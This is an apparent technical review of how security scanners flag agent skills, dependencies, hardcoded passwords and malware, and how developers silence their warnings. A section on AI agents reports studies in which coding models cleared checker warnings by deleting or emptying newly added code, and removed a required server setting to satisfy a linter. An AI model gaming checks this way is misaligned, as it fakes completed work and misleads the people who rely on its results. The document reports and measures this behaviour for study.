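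Catalogues flag a large share of their skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three catalogues and the code-hosting site GitHub. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, Skills.sh 23.0% and SkillsDirectory 6.0%. Differences in the skills listed explain some of the gap between ClawHub and Skills.sh, but much of it must come from their scanners, because the gap shrinks when the same scanner checks both. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills on ClawHub and 14.0% of those on Skills.sh, and an analyser the researchers built on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%.

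The share flagged rises further when a whole project is judged by its worst skill. On Skills.sh, at least one of the catalogue's scanners flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of repositories (folders that hold a project's files) contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with a skill that had been installed more than 1,000 times, the share was 61%. Chance alone could produce a similar increase. If a scanner flags 10% of harmless skills at random, a repository with ten harmless skills has a 65% chance of containing at least one flagged skill.

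### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners make mistakes because they examine a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that asks for cloud passwords may look alarming by itself but ordinary in the repository of a tool for managing cloud servers. To test this, they took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analyser had flagged, paired each with a repository that contained it, and drew a random sample. After some downloads failed, 2,887 pairs remained. A language model then read parts of each repository and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

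The 0.52% figure is not the scanners' precision, because the 15 pairs include only cases in which the skill matched its repository, the repository looked suspicious, and it was not a security tool. A malicious skill in an otherwise innocent repository would not have counted. Such skills may be uncommon, but 121 pairs, or 4.2%, got a low score for context, meaning that the skill had little to do with its repository or the repository was new, small or little used. The model also received only a small part of each project, with at most 100 lines from each of three files besides the documentation.

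People checked very few of these judgments. Two researchers tried to inspect 20 repositories, found 18 still available, and judged all 18 harmless. However, if one in ten of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would miss all of the malicious ones about 15% of the time. ClawHub, which flagged the most skills, is missing from this part of the study because its skills had no GitHub repository to compare them with.

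The study does support the claim that most of the flagged skills were harmless, even though two automated analysers had agreed on every one. That agreement should have raised precision considerably if the analysers' errors had been independent. The errors probably weren't independent, because both analysers judged the skills without seeing the surrounding project.

A smaller check of ClawHub, flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit*, supports the same conclusion. It searched 1,500 skills with text patterns, which rated 12.6% of them critical. A second tool, which scores findings against a written rubric, confirmed 9 of those 188 cases, so the patterns had a precision of about 5%. The second tool was the author's own, and only 26 of the 37 skills it flagged had the right label. It also did not look for prompt injection in prose, so the patterns may have been right about some cases that it dismissed.

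### Why scanners disagree

If most alerts are mistakes, different scanners should often flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found this when they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. The GPT-5.3 analyser flagged 27% of all the skills on Skills.sh and 33% of those that Cisco's scanner had flagged, so an alert from Cisco's scanner was very weak evidence that the analyser would flag the same skill.

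*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, rejects the conclusion that such disagreement is noise. The researchers work for the foundation that runs ClawHub and for NVIDIA, which makes the SkillSpector scanner, so they have a stake in the answer. Their dataset covers 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026, with results from three scanners. VirusTotal checks files with about seventy antivirus engines, a static scanner searches text and code for dangerous patterns, and SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to look for risks such as excessive permissions.

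Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468, or 0.69% of the whole dataset, were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. Antivirus software looks for threats such as a password-stealing program hidden in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for non-malicious skills that request too much access. On this view, low agreement between the scanners is not a cause for concern.

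The figure of 81.9% is weaker evidence for either view than it looks. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, VirusTotal 5,225 and the static scanner 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the other two flagged, at least 71% of the flagged skills would have had only one flag, because SkillSpector flagged so many more. It accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills with a single flag. It also agreed with the static scanner on 79% of the skills that the static scanner flagged. All three scanners flagged the same skill nearly three times as often as they would have by chance.

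Koc and colleagues' main evidence that the scanners specialise comes from ClawHub's final verdicts. ClawHub rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious, where "suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, or 6.8%. VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector seems to specialise in suspicious skills and VirusTotal in malicious ones.

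However, only 14 of the 206 malicious skills have a SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14. The low figure of 6.8% therefore reflects missing results and doesn't measure how well SkillSpector recognises malware. The verdicts also aren't an independent check on the scanners. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, produced them after seeing the scanners' results, so VirusTotal may agree with the malicious verdicts partly because its results influenced them.

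The contents of the skills provide better evidence that the scanners specialise. Only about a fifth of the skills in the dataset include any files besides `SKILL.md`, and a tenth include code. Antivirus engines can find little in the rest, but SkillSpector can still examine the instructions. Its most common finding concerned permissions, which VirusTotal doesn't assess. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, because it uses the login session of the user's desktop app. ClawHub rated it clean because the skill discloses what it does.

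So the scanners would disagree even if none of them made mistakes, but this doesn't show that they are right about the things they look for or that their flags are good evidence of malice. If ClawHub's verdicts are roughly correct and 0.3% of its skills are malicious, then by the ceiling described above at most 0.6% of SkillSpector's flags can be on malicious skills. Koc and colleagues would accept this, since they describe those flags as advice about risk. Noise seems a better explanation for the disagreement between Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analyser, which examined the same skills for much the same dangers and still agreed only slightly more often than chance would suggest.

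If scanners disagree mostly because of noise, it makes sense for an operator to act only when several agree. If they disagree because they specialise, that policy would discard good alerts, since an antivirus match on a known password stealer needs no confirmation from a scanner that checks permissions.

Neither study can settle the matter, because neither has human-checked labels for its whole collection. Koc and colleagues say that people have confirmed some of the skills in their dataset as malicious, but the team has not released those labels. They suggest adding a set of human-labelled skills, drawn mainly from cases where the scanners disagree. To measure precision, reviewers would have to judge each flag against the danger its scanner is meant to detect, and separately decide whether the skill is malicious. To measure recall, they would also have to check some of the 31,853 skills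 that no scanner flagged.

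## Package names as identities in dependency scanning

A package name identifies one particular piece of software, unlike a variable name such as `password`, which only describes what it refers to and can usually be changed freely. If a project requires version 1.3.0 of a hypothetical package called `leafplot`, the installer fetches whatever the package's owner published under that name and version, even if the name doesn't describe it. A dependency scanner relies on the same name and version.

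A scanner that identifies packages by name doesn't depend on the meaning of a word, so it avoids the kind of error that the baseball rule produced with "steal". But two packages may share a name, and the same flawed code may appear under several names.

### From a list of packages to an alert

The scanner first finds the files that list a project's packages. Programmers write a *manifest*, which often gives a range of acceptable versions. The installer may then write a *lockfile*, which records the exact versions it chose. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of construction software, used lockfiles wherever they existed. If there is only a manifest, the scanner has to work out which versions an installer would choose today, and these may differ from the ones the project originally used.

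Next, the scanner adds the packages that those packages need in turn. In *Identifying Challenges for OSS Vulnerability Scanners*, Dann, Plate and colleagues (2021) studied 7,024 Java projects at the software company SAP and found that 79% of the packages came in this way. The complete list is called a software bill of materials.

The scanner then checks each entry against a database such as OSV, which combines reports of flaws from more than 20 software ecosystems. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) explains that a scanner can query OSV for known flaws in a given version of a package. Suppose OSV lists a flaw in `leafplot` that was introduced in version 1.2.0 and fixed in 1.3.5. The project uses 1.3.0, which is in between, so the scanner raises an alert.

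Scanners can disagree about whether a release falls within a vulnerability entry's affected range. If the range covers versions before 1.3.5, the test release 1.3.5-beta strictly falls within it. But some tools ignore test releases unless the entry mentions them, according to Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*.

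The scanner never opens `leafplot`'s code during this process. The alert means somebody has recorded a flaw under that name and version, and the flaw may be in a part of the package the project never uses.

### Matches with the wrong package

A user of the scanner Grype complained on GitHub that it had flagged `expo`, a package for the Elixir programming language. The flaw was in an unrelated iOS package with the same name.

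Confusion is more likely when databases name software differently. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US government, lists vendors and products, whereas GitHub's database lists the ecosystem, the package and its version. *Say Goodbye to False Positives*, published by Anchore, describes this difference as one of the biggest problems for the company's scanner, Grype. To solve it, Anchore eventually stopped matching on the NVD's product names and relied mainly on GitHub's database, according to its *When Good Scanners Flag Bad Results*.

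A product name may also cover too much. Dann and colleagues cite a 2018 flaw in `spring-webmvc`, one library in the Spring framework for Java. The NVD entry named the whole framework, so a scanner that relied on it would also flag projects that used only Spring's other libraries. Linux distributions create a similar problem when they split one project into many packages. In *Indirect matches (vulnerabilities affecting the upstream packages) are sometimes too broad*, a Grype user pointed out that the scanner would attribute all the flaws of PHP 8.3 to every package whose name began with `php8.3-`.

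Schott, Ponta and colleagues (2025), in *Bytecode-centric Detection of Known-to-be-vulnerable Dependencies in Java Projects*, found NVD entries for the Jetty web server that listed no versions. A scanner that relies only on such an entry must flag every version or none. If it flags every version, installing the fixed one won't clear the alert.

Stricter matching would remove many of these false alarms but would also miss real flaws. In the GitHub thread *The maven plugin does not take into account the vendor*, a user of the scanner Dependency-Check objected that it ignored the vendor's name and so confused different products. Another participant replied that a *fork*, a separately maintained copy of a project, often has a new vendor but the same flaws. On this view, a few false alarms that users can see and suppress are better than unreported flaws. I find that persuasive only where someone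 has time to look at the alerts.

### Five tools with identical lists

Mandl and colleagues measured how much current tools disagree when given the same packages. They took 1,000 entries from OSV, 250 for each of four ecosystems. Each entry links a flaw to an exact version of a package. In March 2026 they gave these packages and versions to five tools.

| Tool | OSV entries found, of 1,000 | Other flaws reported | Share of reports found in OSV |
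|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 961 | 326 | 75% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 948 | 931 | 50% |
| Dependency-Track | 907 | 322 | 74% |
| Snyk | 902 | 496 | 65% |
| OSS Index | 614 | 237 | 72% |

The scores measure agreement with OSV, which has gaps, so some of the other flaws may be real. Many of the entries also overlap. The 250 entries for npm, the JavaScript catalogue, involve only 19 distinct numbered flaws, so a tool that lacks one record can miss many entries. This may be why OSS Index found only 79 of the 250.

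The tools' results differed widely even though they had no packages to discover and no code to interpret. Mandl and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in which flaws each database covers and how it records names and versions. Disagreement can be greater when tools have to find the packages themselves. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools examined the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies.

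### Flawed code under another name

Programmers often change a library's name or packaging for ordinary engineering reasons. Dann and colleagues found four kinds of change at SAP. Some developers patched a library and added a suffix such as `fix` to its version. Others bundled several libraries into one file to make them easier to distribute, and some of these bundles had lost the records of their contents. Developers also repackaged libraries, adding a prefix to the names inside to avoid clashes with another copy.

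To test how this affects scanners, Dann and colleagues chose seven popular libraries and 16 reports of flaws in them, 12 of which they had judged correct and 4 false. They built one project with the original libraries and four more, each with the same libraries changed in one of these ways. The table shows the share of the 12 real flaws that each scanner found.

| Scanner | Original | Patched | Bundled | Bundled, records removed | Repackaged |
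|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-Check | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| GitHub Security Alerts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial scanner C2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial scanner C3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eclipse Steady | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Eclipse Steady held up best because it looks for the flawed code itself, but it still relies on the names inside that code, and repackaging changes those names. Its perfect score on the original libraries means little, since the researchers used its reports to build the test. The table omits a sixth scanner because the paper is inconsistent about whether that scanner could handle repackaged libraries.

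The earlier study tested only twelve flaws, and Schott and colleagues later found mistakes in two of its cases. They ran a larger version with 56 libraries, counting only flaws that both their own scanner and the tool being compared had reported in the originals. GitHub's Dependabot still reported 56 of 57 flaws after patching but none after any kind of bundling. OSV-Scanner reported none of its 64 after patching. Dependency-Check still reported 56 of 78 in repackaged libraries, far better than in the earlier study, so Schott and colleagues could only partly confirm the earlier results.

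These changes are common in real projects. In *Uncovering Hidden Inclusions of Vulnerable Dependencies in Real-World Java Projects*, Schott, Ponta and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 popular Java projects and found bundled or repackaged libraries with known flaws in 899 of them. The usual list of packages omitted these libraries, so OSV-Scanner missed them. The researchers found them by computing a fingerprint of each piece of compiled code, then a second fingerprint with the package names removed. If every fingerprint from a flawed library also appeared in a larger package, they concluded that the package contained the library. Many of the projects may never run the flawed code, but their developers would not know from the scan that there was anything to check.

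### Measuring how alike two names are

Some scanners also examine package names to find malware. An attacker may publish malware under a name that resembles a popular package's, hoping that people will install it by mistake, so these scanners compare each little-known name with the names of popular packages.

The simplest measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. The distance from `leafplot` to `leefplots` is 2, with one edit to replace the `a` with an `e` and another to add the `s`. A single edit isn't enough because the extra letter requires an insertion, which can't remove the `a`.

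Two legitimate packages could be called `corvid`, for recording sightings of crows, and `covid`, for plotting infections. Their names are only one edit apart, so by this measure they look more suspicious than `leefplots`.

Edit distance also misses names that are alike in meaning or construction. The real packages `bz2file` and `bzip` are four edits apart, though a programmer might confuse them. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that also turns each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the fragments it contains. Similar names should get similar numbers. On 1,239 real attacks, edit distance recognised 80% of the pairs and the embeddings 90%. But the researchers used randomly paired names for the harmless examples, and random names are seldom as close as `corvid` and `covid`.

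### What metadata adds

Legitimate packages often have names like those of popular ones. A package that extends `lodash` may be called `lodash-utils`, and `catplotlib` deliberately plays on `matplotlib`. Others are forks, mirrors or projects that have moved. An earlier detector had flagged 640,482 packages in which its developers found no malware. Jiang and colleagues sampled 626 of these, found 601 still available, and judged 464 harmless. They suspected the other 137 were impostors whose owners had not yet added anything malicious.

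ConfuGuard therefore checks a package's *metadata*, the information published alongside the code. The checks include whether the two packages serve different purposes, share a maintainer or have proper documentation. ConfuGuard uses a language model for some of these checks and computes a risk score as a weighted sum of the results.

Jiang and colleagues report that the metadata check reduced the false positive rate from 77% to 13%, but the figures aren't comparable. The 77% is the share of sampled alerts that were wrong. After the check, 72 harmless packages and 80 suspected impostors still had alerts, so the comparable figure is 47%. The check cleared 84% of the harmless packages, which is a large improvement. But it also cleared 56 of the 136 suspected impostors it assessed, and 57 of 443 known attacks.

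ConfuGuard did worse in commercial use, where it flagged 532 (52%) of 1,023 packages that a security company's analysts had labelled harmless. Some of those labels may be wrong, because the analysts left many hard-to-confirm cases unreviewed. Neither collection shows how often ConfuGuard would flag an ordinary package, because both consist of packages that had already attracted suspicion.

One of the false alarms was about a package that belonged to a customer of the company. The package had no documentation and a name close to another package's. The customer felt the alert had harmed its reputation, and the company responded by creating a list of approved customers whose packages the detector would skip.

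*AgentGuard* (2026) criticises detectors that rely on package metadata being truthful. It distinguishes information that a package's owner can easily manipulate, such as the description, from information that is harder to manipulate, such as the package's age.

### Why an impostor can't choose any name

Malware called `leefplots` depends on people mistaking it for `leafplot`. Renaming it `stonebarge` would leave the code just as harmful but weaken the attack, because nobody looking for `leafplot` would install it by accident. By contrast, a programmer could rename the function `steal_rate` without losing anything, and a flaw in a bundled library is equally exploitable whatever the library is called.

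A look-alike name is useful evidence even when the code appears harmless. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 confirmed attacks on npm and found that in 32 of them, the attacker waited at least five days before adding malware. During that time, a scanner that read only the code would have found nothing wrong, although the misleading name was already there.

Before releasing a package, an honest author can usually pick a more distinctive name with little trouble, which makes users less likely to install the wrong package. Renaming to avoid an alert therefore also removes some of the danger that the rule exists to prevent, which is not true of most lexical rules. Once other projects depend on a package, they all have to change when it is renamed, so an exemption like the one for the security company's customer may be more practical.

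Comparing package names hinders attackers only when they need to imitate another package. The attackers who compromised litellm and telnyx in 2026 published malware under the packages' real names, so comparing names would not have exposed it.

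## Variable names in linters and secret scanners, and how warnings get silenced

Security linters and secret scanners use variable names as clues because a name may be the only sign of what a value is for. The string `"sunflower"` could be a plant in a gardening program or the password to a database. If a program stores it in a variable called `password`, it is probably a password, and anyone who can read the code can read it too.

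### Guessing what a variable holds

Bandit, the Python linter, has three rules about passwords written into source code. The first, described in Bandit's *B105*, reports a string if the program assigns it to a variable, dictionary key or class attribute whose name looks like a password's, or compares it with such a variable. B106 covers strings that a program passes to a function under such a name, and B107 covers strings used as a function's default values.

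The documentation lists seven words, including "password", "pass", "secret" and "token". The pattern in the source code, which appears in Bandit's *general hardcoded password*, also requires the word to be the whole name or to have an underscore between it and the rest. On some invented, harmless lines, the first rule gives these results:

| Code | Alert? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `mountain_pass = "Brenner"` | Yes | `pass` follows an underscore |
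| `pass_mark = "40"` | Yes | `pass` precedes an underscore |
| `pass_mark = 40` | No | The value is a number, and the rule covers only strings |
| `secret_santa = "Ada"` | Yes | `secret` precedes an underscore |
| `if token == "comma":` | Yes | The line compares a string with a variable called `token` |
| `compass = "north"` | No | No underscore separates `pass` from the rest |
| `secretarial_fee = "20"` | No | No underscore separates `secret` from the rest |

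The rule doesn't check what the string contains, so it flags even `password = ""` but misses a real password stored under an unlisted name. Bandit's documentation warns that the rule can be noisy. Its alerts read only "Possible hardcoded password" and carry low severity and medium confidence, whereas the invented baseball rule labeled its match a high-severity theft of data.

CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, treats a name as sensitive if it matches a pattern for things like passwords, account details or certificates and doesn't match any pattern on a list of exclusions. The exclusions cover names that suggest hashed or encrypted data, and ordinary words that happen to contain a sensitive term, such as "concert" (which contains "cert"), "wildcard" ("card") and "coauthor" ("oauth", the name of a login standard). The documentation for an early version of CodeQL's Rust library doesn't include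 "wildcard" or "coauthor", so the list has probably grown as people found more accidental matches.

A sensitive name doesn't always trigger an alert by itself. CodeQL can trace data through a program, so a check may use names to choose which values to follow, then raise an alert only if one reaches a risky place, such as a log file. The documented exclusions don't cover `secret_santa`, but such a check wouldn't flag it unless the program exposed its value.

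The exclusion for hashed data also relies on names. If a programmer removes the hashing but forgets to rename `hashed_password`, the scanner will wrongly treat the value as safe.

### Secret scanners and the surrounding code

Some companies start every key they issue with the same few characters, so a scanner can find these keys without knowing the variable's name. Ordinary passwords have no such format. To find them, scanners have often relied on broad text patterns or on *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a string's characters are. Access keys are usually random and so have high entropy, but so do many harmless identifiers.

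*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) examined 50 false positives from each tool it compared and traced many of them to broad patterns and entropy checks, which flagged things like dummy strings. One tool skipped HTML files to avoid false positives, so it could not find any secrets in them.

GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a step GitHub has tried, in which a language model reviews possible secrets before the developer sees them. The model receives a short summary of the value's use in the program, not the entire file. The value is probably a real credential if the program assigns it to a variable and later puts it in an authentication header or passes it to a database client, but probably not if the program only uses it to label a record.

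GitHub reports that this step removed 75.76% of false alerts, against a target of 65%. The test set contained only alerts that customers had confirmed as false. GitHub mentions hundreds of them in the text but gives 1,500 in a chart. If the percentage is a simple share, 1,500 must be a rounded figure, because no whole number out of 1,500 comes to 75.76%.

A test set without real secrets can't show how many real secrets the model would dismiss. A filter that discarded three quarters of all alerts at random would have scored about as well on it. GitHub says detection performance remained strong but gives no figure.

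### What a developer can do about a warning

If the warning is right, the developer should fix the problem. For a password in the source code, that means moving it somewhere safer and changing it, because old copies of the code still contain the old one.

If the warning is wrong, the developer may still be able to improve the code by adding a check that makes its safety evident. Pigweed, a Google project that provides software for small embedded devices, recommends this for false alarms from AI scanners. The example in Pigweed's *Handling false positives* is a line that divides a length of time by the number of completed items, which a scanner may flag as a possible division by zero. If the developer knows that the code only runs when the number isn't zero, Pigweed recommends adding an assertion, a line that halts the program if the number is zero, with a comment giving the number of the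 bug report.

Adding the assertion satisfies the scanner and also improves the code, because the program now tests an assumption the developer had left unstated. If a later change allows a zero, the assertion will fail at that line and point to the cause. However, Pigweed's usual assertions are meant for debugging, so a project that switches them off in its finished product gets the test only during development.

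Some assumptions are too complicated or resource-intensive to test while the program runs. For these, Pigweed's developers write a security note, a comment between special markers that its AI scanners are instructed to heed. The sample note explains why an object that seems to be used after it is deleted never is. Such notes also help human readers, but nothing enforces them, and they will stay in place if somebody later changes the code they describe. The bug number at least lets a reviewer look up the original reasoning. When similar false alarms recur, Pigweed asks developers to update the module's threat model, a document about the dangers the module faces.

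A written policy can silence warnings for a whole project. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, with the project's security policy loaded into the scanner. The scanner dismissed one small memory leak because the policy excludes small leaks, and the scan produced less noise than comparable scans of projects without a policy.

Developers can also suppress a warning, usually with a comment such as `# pylint: disable=invalid-name`, which makes the linter Pylint ignore a name that breaks its conventions. This comment doesn't explain why the warning was wrong, but developers can add a reason so that others can check the exception. Microsoft (2025) updated its C++ analysis tool to better track suppressions and their justifications.

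The remaining option is to rename the variable. Sometimes this is the correct fix, because the warning is about the name. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class called `code_reader`, which breaks Python's naming conventions until it is renamed `CodeReader`. Even then, renaming isn't always best. One developer in the study reported keeping the unconventional name `getvalue` and suppressing the warning because an outside library used the same name.

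Renaming a variable can also give the reader new information. Many linters warn about unused variables, since they are often mistakes, but make an exception for names that begin with an underscore. A programmer who needs only the first of two values can write `name, _score = read_row()`. The underscore silences the warning and shows other programmers that the score was ignored deliberately.

Renaming is different when the name is only a clue to something else. Changing `pass_mark` to `minimum_score` would clear Bandit's alert and leave the line just as easy to understand. But if a developer clears an alert on a made-up password in a test file by changing `test_password` to `value`, the next reader can no longer tell that the string stands for a credential. If somebody later replaces it with a real password, Bandit's rule won't fire and a reviewer may not notice. A suppression comment would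 have kept the informative name and shown that somebody had considered the warning.

Programmers sometimes rename things to satisfy a tool. In 2018, a contributor to KmPlot, a program for plotting graphs, titled a change *Rename variable to make scripty happy* (yurchor, 2018). Scripty is an automated script that helps manage translations, not a security scanner. The title gives the motive but doesn't indicate whether the new name was any better.

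### How often developers suppress warnings

Suppressions are easier to count than renamings because they leave a standard comment in the code. Hu and colleagues found 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Fourteen of the projects had none, and one, salt, had 3,200.

More than a third of the suppressions concerned coding conventions, and only 39 concerned security. Pylint is mainly a tool for style and ordinary bugs and may have raised few security warnings, so the low count doesn't mean that developers take those warnings more seriously.

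In ten of the projects, Hu and colleagues checked which warnings each suppression was hiding. Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8%) hid nothing. In some cases a programmer had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. Another 99 suppressions were useless because Pylint's developers had renamed the warning and the comments still used its old name.

A suppression that is left over or covers too much code can hide a new warning that nobody has considered. In one file, a suppression at the top originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but this option is off by default. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, quotes a proposal to add a similar warning to the Java compiler.

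Studies disagree about why developers suppress warnings. Hu and colleagues found that false positives were the most common reason (34.4%), followed by developers' own decisions (26.8%) and poor tool configuration (21.1%). But these figures combine professional Python projects with student projects in Java and JavaScript, where 51 of the false positives came from a single fault in one parser. In the Python projects alone, developers understood and chose not to fix 49% of the suppressed warnings, often because they preferred their own conventions, while 31% were false positives. The Python percentages are based on only 206 warnings.

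Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, seem to find something very different. They searched 1,425 Java projects that use the bug-finding tools FindBugs or SpotBugs, and sampled 368 warning suppressions from configuration files and 340 from code annotations. False positives made up only 5% of the first sample and 4% of the second. Technical debt, meaning real problems developers had put off fixing, made up 27% and 34%.

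Much of the difference comes from the definition of a false positive. Liargkovas and colleagues separately count warnings that match the rule's description but rest on a wrong assumption about the code, and these account for another 40% and 34%. Adding them to the false positives gives 45% and 38%, not far from Hu and colleagues' figures. Under either definition, a large minority of suppressions hide correct warnings.

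Neither study counts renamings. A programmer who renames a variable to clear an alert leaves no comment, and the change looks like any other edit in the project's history.

### AI agents that make warnings go away

Apparently no one has published a count of how often AI coding agents add suppression comments to avoid fixing a problem. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because some agents are supposed to suppress warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system that decides whether a warning is right, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. Its instructions favour a comment that covers a single line, since a broader suppression might hide other warnings. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. If they can't clear an error without changing what the program does, they suppress it with a comment that marks a bug for human review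 or explains why the code is valid.

The nearest measurement is of a cruder way to silence a warning, deleting the code that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested Claude models on 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, each of which added a small feature and contained at least one planted violation of the project's rules. In one condition, the agents received warnings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Each model made 125 attempts.

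CodeAssure normally also flags an agent's removal of a file that the change had added. With that check switched off, the agents eliminated the violation by deleting or emptying a new file, or by undoing the change, in 19 attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5, 29 with Sonnet 5.5 and 17 with Fable 5.1. With it switched on, the numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, which is a reason for caution about the product's reported performance. But the deletions are easy to verify, and a checker that looked only for the violation would have counted them as successes.

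Fable 5.1 deleted features even more often, in 44 attempts, when it worked without CodeAssure. It then had no warnings to silence, only an instruction to review the change and fix any problems. The 44 deletions show that the model often discards a feature instead of repairing it, but not that it does so to satisfy a scanner. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests, and doing so might have discouraged some of the deletions.

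Clearing a warning may also leave the danger in place. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran a security linter while three models were writing Python programs. Whenever the linter raised an alert, their system removed the flagged code, showed the model the alert and had it continue. They compared this and similar methods with unguided programming on tasks that tend to trigger alerts. In all 12 comparisons, linter feedback significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two.

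With one version of the method, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that worked without alerts rose from 10% to 57%, while the share that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share that worked without alerts rose from 19% to 44%, but the share that worked and were secure fell from 35% to 31%. The models were not necessarily hiding flaws, because between 39% and 52% of the working programs with alerts were already secure, and clearing those alerts could not have made them safer. The security figures are rough because they come from a language model, which agreed with two human experts on about 73% of a sample. The experts agreed with each other on 66%.

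The models also cleared alerts that they should have ignored. In another set of tasks, the instructions required a server to accept connections from other machines, but the linter flagged the setting that allows this. Under the prompt, the task took priority over any conflicting alert. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically left a server that other machines could not reach.

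## Renaming and obfuscation in malware detection

Bandit's password rule looks for words that any programmer might use, whereas the rules in a malware scanner are more often based on a particular piece of malware. An analyst with a few copies of the malware looks for text that they share and other software lacks, then writes a rule, called a *signature*, that searches for that text. The malware's author can replace the text with other ordinary text or make it unreadable. A scanner is more likely to notice unreadable text, but many legitimate programs contain it too.

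### How an analyst writes a signature

Compiled programs still contain readable text, such as error messages, file names and version numbers. According to *Living off the Analyst* (2024), some analysts rely mainly on a command that lists this text when they write signatures.

*Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure for writing a Yara rule. The analyst inspects several malicious files by hand to find what they have in common, drafts a rule, and tries it on a collection that includes harmless files. If the rule misses malware or flags harmless files, the analyst adjusts it and tries again.

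One analyst's rule in the paper searches for three strings: `191231235959Z0U1`, `downloader` and `1.0.2.417`. The first looks like part of a digital certificate that expired at the end of 2019, and the last looks like a version number. None would be much use alone, since many legitimate programs contain the word "downloader", for example, so the rule matches only files that contain all three.

Few legitimate programs will match that rule, but it will also miss the malware's next release if the version number changes. Joining the strings with "or" would catch the next release, along with every legitimate program that contains "downloader". A rule can also require only some of the strings, such as any eight of twenty.

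### Narrow and broad rules

Raff and colleagues compared rules by three professional analysts for 24 malware families, which are groups of closely related malicious programs. A rule was unusable if it flagged 0.1% or more of harmless files. One analyst finished rules for 17 families, and none of them flagged any harmless files. They detected between 15% and 100% of the malware in each family. For the family with 15%, an automatic method that builds a rule by adding one string at a time detected 92%, but it also flagged 81% of the harmless files.

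Experts can also write rules that are too broad. A second analyst spent 78 minutes on a malware family called baldr and wrote a rule that caught the whole family but also flagged 11.8% of the harmless files. The third analyst spent 25 minutes on a rule for baldr that caught two thirds of the family and flagged 0.11% of the harmless files, which was still slightly too many.

Some very broad rules circulate widely. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million public YARA rules and tested the widely shared ones. One looks for Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It accepts any unbroken run of twelve such characters, so it would match the word "misunderstanding". This rule raised 1,337 false alarms on harmless software, while a rule that combined specific sequences of machine code with their position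 in the file raised none.

Narrow rules need regular replacement because malware changes, but few public collections are updated regularly. Collections copied rules from one another a median of 4.2 years after the rules first appeared. Only 31% of the collections had changed in the previous year.

Broad rules have also been used on agent skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a set of YARA rules flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 49 of 60 harmless ones. An alert from these rules multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by only about 1.1, so an operator learns almost nothing from it. Another pattern-based tool, OSS Detect Backdoor, raised an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one.

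### How obfuscation differs from renaming

*Obfuscation* makes code or text hard to read, whether to protect it, shrink it or conceal what it does. An obfuscated program still works as before. In *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), a standard obfuscation tool turned a program that prints "Hello World!" from six tokens into 790. Tokens are the pieces into which a language model divides text.

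Obfuscation often includes renaming. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes a Google tool for undoing obfuscation, lists replacing descriptive names with unintuitive ones among the common techniques. However, a rename can clear an alert without looking like obfuscation. If the author of the baseball file changes `steal_rate` to `success_rate`, the new name is ordinary English, and nobody who sees only the new file can tell that it was changed. Changing it to `_0xe4ef5a` would clear the same alert but leave a name that no one would choose for a baseball statistic.

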